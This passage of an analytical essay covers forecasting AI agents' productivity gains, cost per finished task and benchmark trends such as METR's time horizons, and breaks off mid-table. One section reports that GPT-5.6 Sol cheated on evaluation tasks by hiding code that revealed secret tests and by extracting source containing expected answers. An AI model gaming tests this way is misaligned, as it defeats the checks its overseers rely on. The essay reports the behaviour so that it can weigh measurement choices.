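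METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off more people. Some participants found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. This is partly because a trial has to define which time it measures. A developer who runs three agents at once may wait longer for each task but spend less of her own time on it. METR thinks that developers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than those in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

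In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher estimated that seven of METR's technical staff saved time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on tasks they chose to do with Claude Code in January. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the gain in productivity was substantially lower, because doing some tasks ten times as fast doesn't mean people do ten times as much valuable work.

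METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the difference is that people do extra tasks once AI makes them quick. A researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but matters little to the project.

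The survey covers newer tools than the trials do, but its figures are opinions. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the trial was finding a slowdown among its developers. The survey and the trial covered different people, but the contrast is a reason to lower the survey's estimates for 2026 too.

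### How much extra code reaches users

Records of finished work avoid the problem of asking people. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with data on their AI use, and compared developers who adopted each kind of tool with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by a cumulative 40%, 140% and 180%, respectively.

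Software releases increased much less than coding activity. According to MIT Sloan, a 180% increase in coding activity came with 50% more projects and 30% more releases. For interactive agents alone, IT Brew reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to work that people still have to do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and at 0 they are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. For an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula for output Y from AI effort A and human effort H, with equal weights, is

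Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The equal weights are an assumption for illustration. If both inputs start at 1, doubling AI effort (A) alone raises output by 21%, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. Under Amdahl's law, output could double if half the job were automatable.

Some of the gap may have other causes. Agents may save their changes more often than people do, which adds commits without adding work, and a single release can contain more improvements than before. Total app usage also depends on the hours people spend on their devices, which new apps can't increase much. The 30% is still a better starting point than the 180% for forecasting finished products.

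*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows where the delay builds up at one software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

In the tenth month, the firm averaged 44.3 pull requests per active developer, about twice the 21.2 of early 2025. Part of that rise may have had nothing to do with AI, so He et al. compared each developer's output with that developer's earlier output and with colleagues' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, with a jump of about 12% at first use and the rest building up as developers used the tools more.

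The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The size of the gain is less certain, because two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The firm did not limit AI spending, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which fits the slowdown METR found in mature projects.

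The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took 22% longer from first commit to merge or closure than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Pull requests weren't randomly assigned to be AI-written, so harder work may explain some of the difference. The firm kept up by having people review less. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

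The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though such counts can miss lasting damage to the code. So the firm raised the limit on its gain by automating part of the review. A firm that must have a person check everything, such as an accounting practice, should not expect the same gain.

Such a firm should forecast the reviewer's queue along with the agent's speed. If work arrives at random times and varies a lot in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to the end of the check as

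w + c = c / (1 − b),

where b is the share of the reviewer's time that checking fills. With 30-minute checks, a reviewer who is busy half the time returns work after an hour on average. At 80% it takes two and a half hours, which matches the accountant in the example, and at 95% it takes ten.

Suppose the faster model leads the firm to send the accountant 10% more closings, so that checking fills 88% of her time. The average time for the wait and check rises from 150 minutes to 250. The agent's run falls from 30 minutes to 18, but a closing now takes about 6.7 hours on average instead of 4.5.

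## Estimating the cost of a finished task

The accountant's half-hour costs the firm money as well as time. The agent's fees are the easiest cost to look up, but a forecast of cost per finished task also has to include computers and software, checking, retries, and the people who do the work the agent can't.

### Adding up the bill

AI companies charge developers by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of one. They charge different prices for new input, cached input (text they have already processed and can reuse) and output. For GPT-6 Astra, Koc and colleagues list $12.50 per million tokens for new input that OpenAI stores for reuse, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. New input that isn't stored costs $10.

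The discount on cached input matters because many harnesses resend the whole history at every step. Suppose the bookkeeping agent from the previous section starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents, each of its 120 steps adds 500 tokens to the history, and it writes 36,000 tokens of output in total. Over the run it sends 4.77 million input tokens, all but 69,500 of which are repeats. At Astra's prices, the repeats cost $4.70, the new input $0.87 and the output $1.80, for a total of $7.37. Without caching, the run would cost about $49.50. A run twice as long would cost about three times as much ($21.83).

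A token count alone is therefore a poor guide to cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the cost of a coding agent running Kimi K3 at low reasoning effort. Cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens but 26.8% of the cost, while output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the cost. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites a method of trimming an agent's history that cuts input tokens by up to 59.7% without lowering success. A 59.7% cut to both cached and uncached input would lower the Kimi K3 agent's cost by about 28%.

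A system's design also affects the cost of a task. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that using several agents together for data analysis multiplied the cost per task by between 1.7 and 4, depending on the group of models. With a single agent, a task cost $8.46 with Astra and $0.055 with GLM. The study treats the costs for GLM and Google's Gemini as upper bounds because their usage records don't show how much input was cached. This missing data can by itself make a cost comparison between companies wrong.

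*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends that reports also count tool calls, the running time of the agent's computer and the cost of verifying the result. For the monthly closing, suppose that each run costs $1 for a cloud computer and access to the accounting software, that the accountant costs $60 an hour, and that the average closing takes 1.5 rounds, as before. Suppose also that in one closing out of twenty the agent never succeeds, and a person spends three hours redoing the work.

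| Item | Average cost per closing |
|---|---|
| Tokens (1.5 runs at $7.37) | $11.05 |
| Computer and software (1.5 runs at $1) | $1.50 |
| Accountant's checks (1.5 at $30) | $45.00 |
| Redoing one closing in twenty ($180 each) | $9.00 |
| Total | $66.55 |

Halving the price of tokens would cut the total by about 8%, while shortening the accountant's check from 30 minutes to 20 would cut it by 23%.

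### Two formulas

Let a be what one attempt costs in tokens, tools and computer time, c the cost of checking the result, and p the chance that the attempt succeeds. The average cost per success is

(a + c) / p.

Let N be the average number of attempts needed to finish the task, and p the probability that an attempt succeeds. The agent always makes a first attempt, and with probability 1 − p it has to start again, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p.

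This formula suits work where a firm can discard failed attempts. For example, a firm that uses an agent to search old code for security bugs pays for every search, but nobody has to finish the searches that find nothing. The formula also suits a firm that retries until the agent succeeds, provided that each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier results.

Most office work has to get done whether or not the agent manages it. If a person takes over after one failed attempt and doing the task by hand costs H, the expected cost per task is

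a + c + (1 − p) × H.

Trying the agent once and giving its failures to a person costs less than giving every task to a person when a + c + (1 − p)H < H, which simplifies to (a + c)/p < H. The cost per success is therefore also the break-even human cost for a single attempt, and a firm should leave a task with a person who can do it for less.

H should be the cost of what the person actually does. If the agent's failed work is a usable draft, as some rejected patches in METR's 2025 study seemed to be, H should be the cost of finishing that draft. This matters most when p is close to zero. On Epoch's tasks, where Hong found that no model met an employee's standard, the cost per success would be infinite. The agents could still save money if running them and then checking and correcting their drafts cost less than starting from scratch.

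Both formulas assume that the check catches every failure. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes risk-adjusted cost, which adds the severity of failures and the expense of recovering from them. If the check misses a share m of the failures and each missed failure costs L, the expected cost becomes

a + c + (1 − p) × ((1 − m) × H + m × L).

Suppose p is 62.5%, H is $30, the check misses one failure in ten, and a missed failure costs $200. The missed failures add $6.38 per task. That may be more than the agent and the check cost together.

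### What ShellBench's attempts cost

ShellBench, the benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, gives enough data to fill in the formulas. Koc and colleagues multiplied the tokens in each recorded run by the 18 November 2026 list prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They estimated which tokens were cached, averaged over effort levels and harnesses, and left out the cost of grading.

An attempt cost an estimated $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra, which passed 62.5% of attempts, and $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which passed 61.4%. Dividing cost by pass rate gives $1.76 and $0.31 in tokens per success, so Astra looks almost six times as expensive.

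If a person paid $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each result, that adds $5 per attempt. The cost per success becomes (1.10 + 5)/0.625 = $9.76 for Astra and (0.19 + 5)/0.614 = $8.45 for Sol, so Astra costs only about 15% more. The last column of the table applies the takeover formula, assuming that a person needs half an hour ($30) for each task the agent fails.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per success | Per success with a check | Per task with a check and takeover |
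|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.10 | $1.76 | $9.76 | $17.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.83 | $1.34 | $9.42 | $17.26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.19 | $0.31 | $8.45 | $16.77 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.054 | $0.14 | $12.73 | $23.14 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.014 | $0.07 | $26.67 | $29.37 |

Luna passes only 18.8% of attempts, so a person has to check about five results to find a good one. This checking makes its successes the most expensive, though they are the cheapest when nobody checks them. If a person takes over when Luna fails, using Luna saves a firm 63 cents on a task that costs $30 by hand.

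A hundred attempts cost $91 more with Astra than with Sol and finish about 1.1 more tasks, so Astra is worth paying for only if a person would charge more than about $83 to do a failed task. Even that threshold favors Astra, since a gap this small on 100 tasks could easily be chance.

The harness changed the cost far more than the pass rate. Astra cost $0.60 per attempt in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, and passed slightly more often in Pi. Its token cost per success was $0.92 in Pi and $3.11 in OpenClaw. A buyer who takes the $1.10 average as Astra's cost per attempt could be wrong by nearly a factor of two in either direction.

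### What clustered failures do to the average

The $9.76 for Astra would be the average cost of retrying any task until it succeeds if Astra had the same chance of success on every task and every attempt. But its failures cluster on particular tasks, as the section on reliability showed, so each blind retry is less likely to succeed than the one before.

| Attempt | Tasks attempted | Successes | Cost of each extra success |
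|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 62.5 | $9.76 |
| Second | 37.5 | 8.8 | $26 |
| Third | 28.7 | 3.8 | $46 |

After three rounds the firm has paid an average of $13.50 per finished task, and about 25 of the 100 tasks are still unfinished. It has already spent more than the $976 it would have budgeted for the whole batch by multiplying $9.76 by 100.

Another attempt is worth making only if (a + c)/q is less than H, where q is the chance that this attempt succeeds, given the earlier failures. With H at $30, a second attempt at $26 per success is narrowly worth making, but a third at $46 isn't. Feedback from the person who checked the first result would probably raise q, so a firm should measure q using the instructions it will actually give the agent, including any feedback.

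Failed runs can also cost more than the average attempt if the agent keeps going until it hits a limit. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* cites APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work on which failed or timed-out runs could cost as much as successful ones. A forecast should therefore use the average cost of all attempts, not the cost of a successful demonstration.

### The price of a token and the price of a task

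The token cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so it can fall while the price per token rises. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) compared agents that tied for the top places on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For the four that it could price at list rates, the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The agent with the lowest median cost used the model with the highest price per token.

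GPT-6 Astra is a similar case. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for it as for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at about 60% of the cost per task, which Artificial Analysis attributes mainly to Astra using the fewest tokens of any agent in the index. Conversely, a model with a low price per token can cost more per task if it reasons at length or needs many more steps to reach the same result.

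Savings from price cuts and shorter answers can also compound. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Astra's standard token prices by 20% with the new version, and that this version generated 22% fewer output tokens on one of OpenAI's internal tests. If both held for a firm's work, the firm would pay about 38% less for output. The 22% is OpenAI's own figure, and a firm with different work would have to measure the reduction itself.

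### How fast prices have fallen

Estimates of the fall in AI prices differ by a factor of hundreds, mostly because they follow different things.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running whole benchmarks. They multiplied the tokens that models used, as recorded by Epoch AI, by prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted the equation

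log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time,

where logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The term β₂ gives the change in cost over time at an unchanged score. They fitted it to the models that offered the best value, meaning that no earlier model had both a better score and a lower cost.

The estimated cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the three that resembles agent work, the estimated factor was 4.7, with a 90% range of 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 means the cost rose, so the 13 observations behind this estimate are compatible with no fall at all.

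The cost of running the best-scoring model on these benchmarks meanwhile rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can be true. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the next gain in score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times as much as before.

Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) cites Epoch's detailed estimates, in which the price falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. Zhu also cites a 2026 Epoch report by Emberson and Roodman on the cost of completing tasks. They took the cheapest option for each level of performance, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, and found that the cost had fallen by a factor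 of about 13 a year since 2023.

Zhu's own index covers the wider market. It combines 21,024 list prices with an estimate of each model's capability. In the main estimate, the price per token for models of equal capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% range from 10% to 59%. Prices of models already on sale fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that were better than the old ones at a similar price.

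| Estimate | What it follows | Factor by which the price fell each year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Token prices across the market, at equal capability | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark at an equal score, best-value models | 4.7 to 11.7 |
| Epoch, cited by Zhu | Cost of tasks at equal performance, cheapest route | About 13 |
| Epoch, cited by Zhu | Token price at equal performance | 9 to 900 |

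The high figures apply to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. A firm that approves one model for its staff and changes it once a year should expect something closer to Zhu's figure, or even the 7%. The figures also cover different periods, and Zhu's index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

Zhu tried to build the index that a forecaster of agent costs would most want, the price per completed task at equal quality. The three versions differ even in the direction of change. One shows prices rising by about 36% a year, another shows them more than doubling, and the version Zhu had planned in advance shows a fall of about 38%, with a range from a 77% fall to an 86% rise. The problem is that Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. The first version of the paper reported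 a per-task result, which Zhu withdrew in the November revision. Zhu doesn't treat this as evidence against the decline that Emberson and Roodman found, because the data cover only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier.

Faulty benchmarks affect these estimates too. Zhu's capability scale depends on ten older benchmarks, six of which showed signs that newer models may have seen the answers. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998), but under one method of calculation it reduced the estimated fall in price from 59% a year to 32%. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't show.

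Over the next year, a reasonable range for token cost at fixed quality is from no change to about a tenfold drop, with a central guess of perhaps a threefold drop for a buyer willing to switch models. That guess is a judgment between Zhu's figure and those of Gundlach and colleagues, and better data on agents could change it considerably.

### A vendor's comparison

Companies that sell models also publish cost comparisons, and these get more attention than the studies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, compared models on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task.

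The claim rests on several choices:

- Astra ran at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Fable at its maximum. The blog thezvi calls this chart the most extreme of a selected set, and points out that on Artificial Analysis's general index Fable's lead at the maximum setting turns into a tie at xhigh.
- Astra's score covers all 122 tasks. Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in.
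- The score gives partial credit, so it doesn't show how many tasks either model finished.
- The costs are estimates, not bills.

The nine missing tasks could change the gap in scores but can't explain much of the gap in cost. If Fable averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, its average over all 122 would be between 46% and 54%, depending on how it did on the other nine. The reasoning setting could matter much more. OpenAI says the new Astra cost less than a third as much as the old one on this benchmark. If that means about 30%, Fable at its maximum reasoning setting cost roughly six times as much as the old Astra. On ShellBench, where both models ran at low, medium and high effort, Fable cost 25% less than the old Astra. The tasks differ too, but a cost ratio that is 0.75 on one benchmark and about 6 on another can't serve as a general price comparison between the two companies' models.

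GPT-6.2 Astra may well be much cheaper than Fable 5.2 for this kind of work, and thezvi agrees that OpenAI's models reach a given score at a far lower price on most of the published charts. But until somebody outside OpenAI runs both models at settings a customer would choose, a forecast should use the 5% only as a lower limit on the cost ratio.

Some other claims are easier to use. OpenAI says that on Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, GPT-6.2 Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, with both at their maximum settings. ShellBench, independently of OpenAI, found nearly the same for the previous version of Sol. On a legal benchmark that scores whole assignments, OpenAI reports that Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable at about a sixth of the cost. If those figures are right, Astra's cost per success was less than a twelfth of Fable's. Including the cost of a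 lawyer's check would again make the difference much smaller.

### Forecasting cost at a fixed quality

A firm rarely needs the best score available, so the useful forecast is the lowest cost of reaching a set standard. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, show how much this can differ from the cost of the best score. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra's September run with the Standard harness cost $26,098. ARC Prize's November results, which thezvi reproduces, include costs for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

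| What the buyer wants | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, Standard harness | 62.7% for about $26,100 | 70.3% for $24,200 |
| About 55%, Standard harness | 54.8% for $26,000 to $50,000 | 54.9% for $5,500 |
| About 98%, Provider Adapter harness | 98.0% or more for $17,000 to $23,000 | 98.2% for $1,500 |

In eleven weeks, the cost of the best Standard score barely changed, but the cost of scoring about 55% fell by a factor of five to nine, and the cost of scoring about 98% with the adapter fell by a factor of at least eleven. These falls are too fast to extrapolate, and they come from one benchmark and one company. The September column covers only Astra, so a smaller model might already have reached 55% for less.

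A firm can forecast its own costs by first setting the standard in terms of accepted work, then finding the cheapest current combination of model, harness and effort that meets it. The forecast should apply the expected fall in price only to the token cost, and hold the costs of checking and human labour constant unless there is a separate reason to change them.

Suppose a design studio uses an agent for long projects. In this invented example, each attempt costs $120 in tokens, which is within the budgets used on the Remote Labor Index. A designer's check costs $30, clients would accept 40% of the results, and doing a project by hand costs $400. If the studio redoes rejected projects by hand, the expected cost per project is 120 + 30 + 0.6 × 400 = $390, so the agent currently saves only $10 per project.

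| A year later | Tokens per attempt | Accepted | Expected cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality, no fall in price | $120 | 40% | $390 |
| Same quality, 40% cheaper | $72 | 40% | $342 |
| Same quality, five times cheaper | $24 | 40% | $294 |
| Better quality at today's cost | $120 | 60% | $310 |
| Better quality at three times the cost | $360 | 60% | $550 |

The last row uses the low end of the rise that Gundlach and colleagues found for the best-scoring models. A studio that always bought the strongest agent could end up paying more than it pays its designers, even though the agent had improved and tokens had become cheaper. At 40% acceptance, the cost would be $270 even if tokens were free, because the studio would still pay for the check and for the projects its designers had to do themselves. To get below $270, the studio would need a higher acceptance rate, a quicker check,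 or drafts that designers can finish in less time than a new project takes.

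## Extrapolating benchmark trends over time

The studio's costs a year from now depend heavily on how much of the agent's work clients will accept by then. One way to estimate that is to fit a curve to past benchmark results and extend it, but this only works if the results stay comparable for long enough to show a trend.

Benchmark percentages rarely form a trend that can be extrapolated. Second Thoughts' 2025 blog post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models usually learn to ace a test soon, somebody writes a harder one, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring every task in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. One graph can then include both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and models that write complex programs.

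### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 task set, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in programming and AI research. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR derives a trend from them in five steps.

1. Skilled people do a task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If there are none, a researcher estimates the time.
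2. The model attempts each task several times, and METR records the share of attempts that succeed.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons.

The curve in step 3 is a logistic function. For a task that takes people a time t, the model's chance of success is

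p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate q is h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes and 80% horizon of 15 minutes imply a β very close to 1. With β at exactly 1, the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t), so an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and a third of two-hour tasks.

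To find h and β, METR maximises the weighted sum

Σ w × (S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)),

where S is the share of attempts that succeeded on a task. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of similar tasks in the same family, so 16 variants of one task count four times as much as a single task, not 16 times. METR then redraws the families, tasks and attempts at random and refits the curve many times, which gives a 95% range for each horizon.

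The straight line in step 5 means that horizons double at a constant pace. If H₀ is the horizon on some starting date and D the doubling time, the horizon x days later is

H = H₀ × 2^(x/D).

### Three doubling times from one graph

METR's January 2026 results give three values of D, depending on where the trend line starts. They put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes, and the three values give very different forecasts for a year later.

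| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

The forecasts differ by a factor of nearly five before accounting for measurement error. The 95% range for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, which gives a forecast of 26 to 57 hours instead of 37. The range for the starting value is wider, at 170 to 729 minutes, and gives 20 to 84 hours for the same forecast.

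Fitting a trend to a long period averages out lucky and unlucky results, but a short period reflects how companies train models now. Estimates from a short period also shift more easily. When METR moved from its old task set to the new one, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, while its estimate since 2019 stayed at 196.

The 89-day doubling time fitted to models since 2024 probably also overstates the pace at horizons beyond 30 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold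 increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, so the fit since 2024 starts within this easier range. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) and Opus 4.5 nine months later, both above that range, horizons doubled about every 113 days, though this figure rests on only two models.

Epoch's Capabilities Index offers a rough cross-check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra were released thirteen months apart and differ by 17 points, which by this rule is 3.4 doublings, or one every 115 days.

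These fits all assume a constant pace. In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. If horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of 131 days would fall to 69. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. Naam points out that, in the public record, much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Imas and Garicano, who trace much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Neither catching up nor rapid budget growth can continue indefinitely, so a forecaster should treat the faster pace as one scenario among several.

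### What METR measured next

Measurements of two later models can test the forecasts from Opus 4.5. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June.

| Model | 196-day trend | 131-day trend | 89-day trend | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 hours | 8 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 hours | 17 hours | 28 hours | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |

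Opus 4.6 beat all three forecasts, but the range around its result includes all three. Lee (2026) argues in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that such a result doesn't show whether progress sped up or the measurement came out high by chance. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

GPT-5.6 Sol has three estimates because it often cheated. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gives 11.3 hours with a 95% range of 5 to 40. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative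 long tasks then have no data. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

The scoring rule therefore changed the result more than twentyfold, while the choice of trend changed the forecast by a factor of 2.5. The 11.3-hour figure is the safest of the three for predicting finished work, since a user gains nothing from an answer obtained by cheating. It may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks if it had been unable to cheat.

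METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so Sol's result can't serve as an independent test of that trend. METR's public horizon page lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March, at 16 hours or more. The 89-day trend gave about 14 hours for the end of March. METR warns on the same page that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

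In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, Cotra, who had by then joined METR, called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The June estimate of 11.3 hours for Sol would make her median look reasonable again, while the estimate of 71 hours would put the year's record far above her range. With data like these, we can't tell an error in the pace from an error in the measurement.

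### Why the top of the scale is so uncertain

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR timed people on only five of those 31. Strong models fail too few tasks for a clear estimate of the task length at which their success rate falls to half. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

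Small decisions in the analysis can have large effects on the estimated horizons of strong models. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on the slope β that made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, so recent horizons were up to 20% too long. The estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 was made before the correction and the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 after it, so the true increase may be somewhat larger than these figures suggest.

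METR (2026) explained the mistake on 20 March and tested other reasonable choices on Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Every attempt on tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5.3 hours |

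The 9-hour result is odd because better performance on easy tasks shortens the horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the curve and move its 50% point toward longer tasks. Replacing those failures with successes makes the curve steeper and moves the 50% point back toward shorter tasks.

The private tasks are those whose instructions and solutions are unpublished. Removing the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of a handful from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

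The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's adjustment for this is rough, and METR can't rule out a correction anywhere from zero to 60%. The adjustment also slows the estimated trend: measured from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, the horizon doubles every 104 days with the standard value for Opus 4.6 and every 166 days with the adjusted value.

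METR found that the curve best predicted results on held-out tasks when every model had the same β. It still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction.

### A hindcast on the Remote Labor Index

Success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as human time rises, so a forecaster can't use horizons there and has to extrapolate the automation rate R itself. Constant doubling is the simplest curve:

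R = R₀ × 2^(x/D).

A straight line in log-odds is another:

ln(R / (1 − R)) = a + bx.

Here x is the number of months since the first result. The odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so a success rate of 20% has odds of 1 to 4. With this curve the odds double at regular intervals, and the rate never passes 100%.

METR's method also implies a straight line in log-odds for a fixed task. Its formula rearranges to ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t), so if the horizon h doubles at a constant pace, ln h and the log-odds of success on that task both rise linearly over time.

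The exponential and logistic curves, each fitted to the rates of 2.5% in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026, give different predictions for 10 November. On the exponential curve, the rate doubled 2.66 times in nine months, so the doubling time D is 3.4 months and the rate reaches 35.9% after four more months. On the logistic curve, the log-odds rose from −3.66 to −1.67, or 0.22 a month, and reach −0.79 in November, a rate of 31.2%.

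| Method | Forecast for November 2026 | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| No change since July | 15.8% | −25.5 |
| Straight line in percentages | 21.7% | −19.6 |
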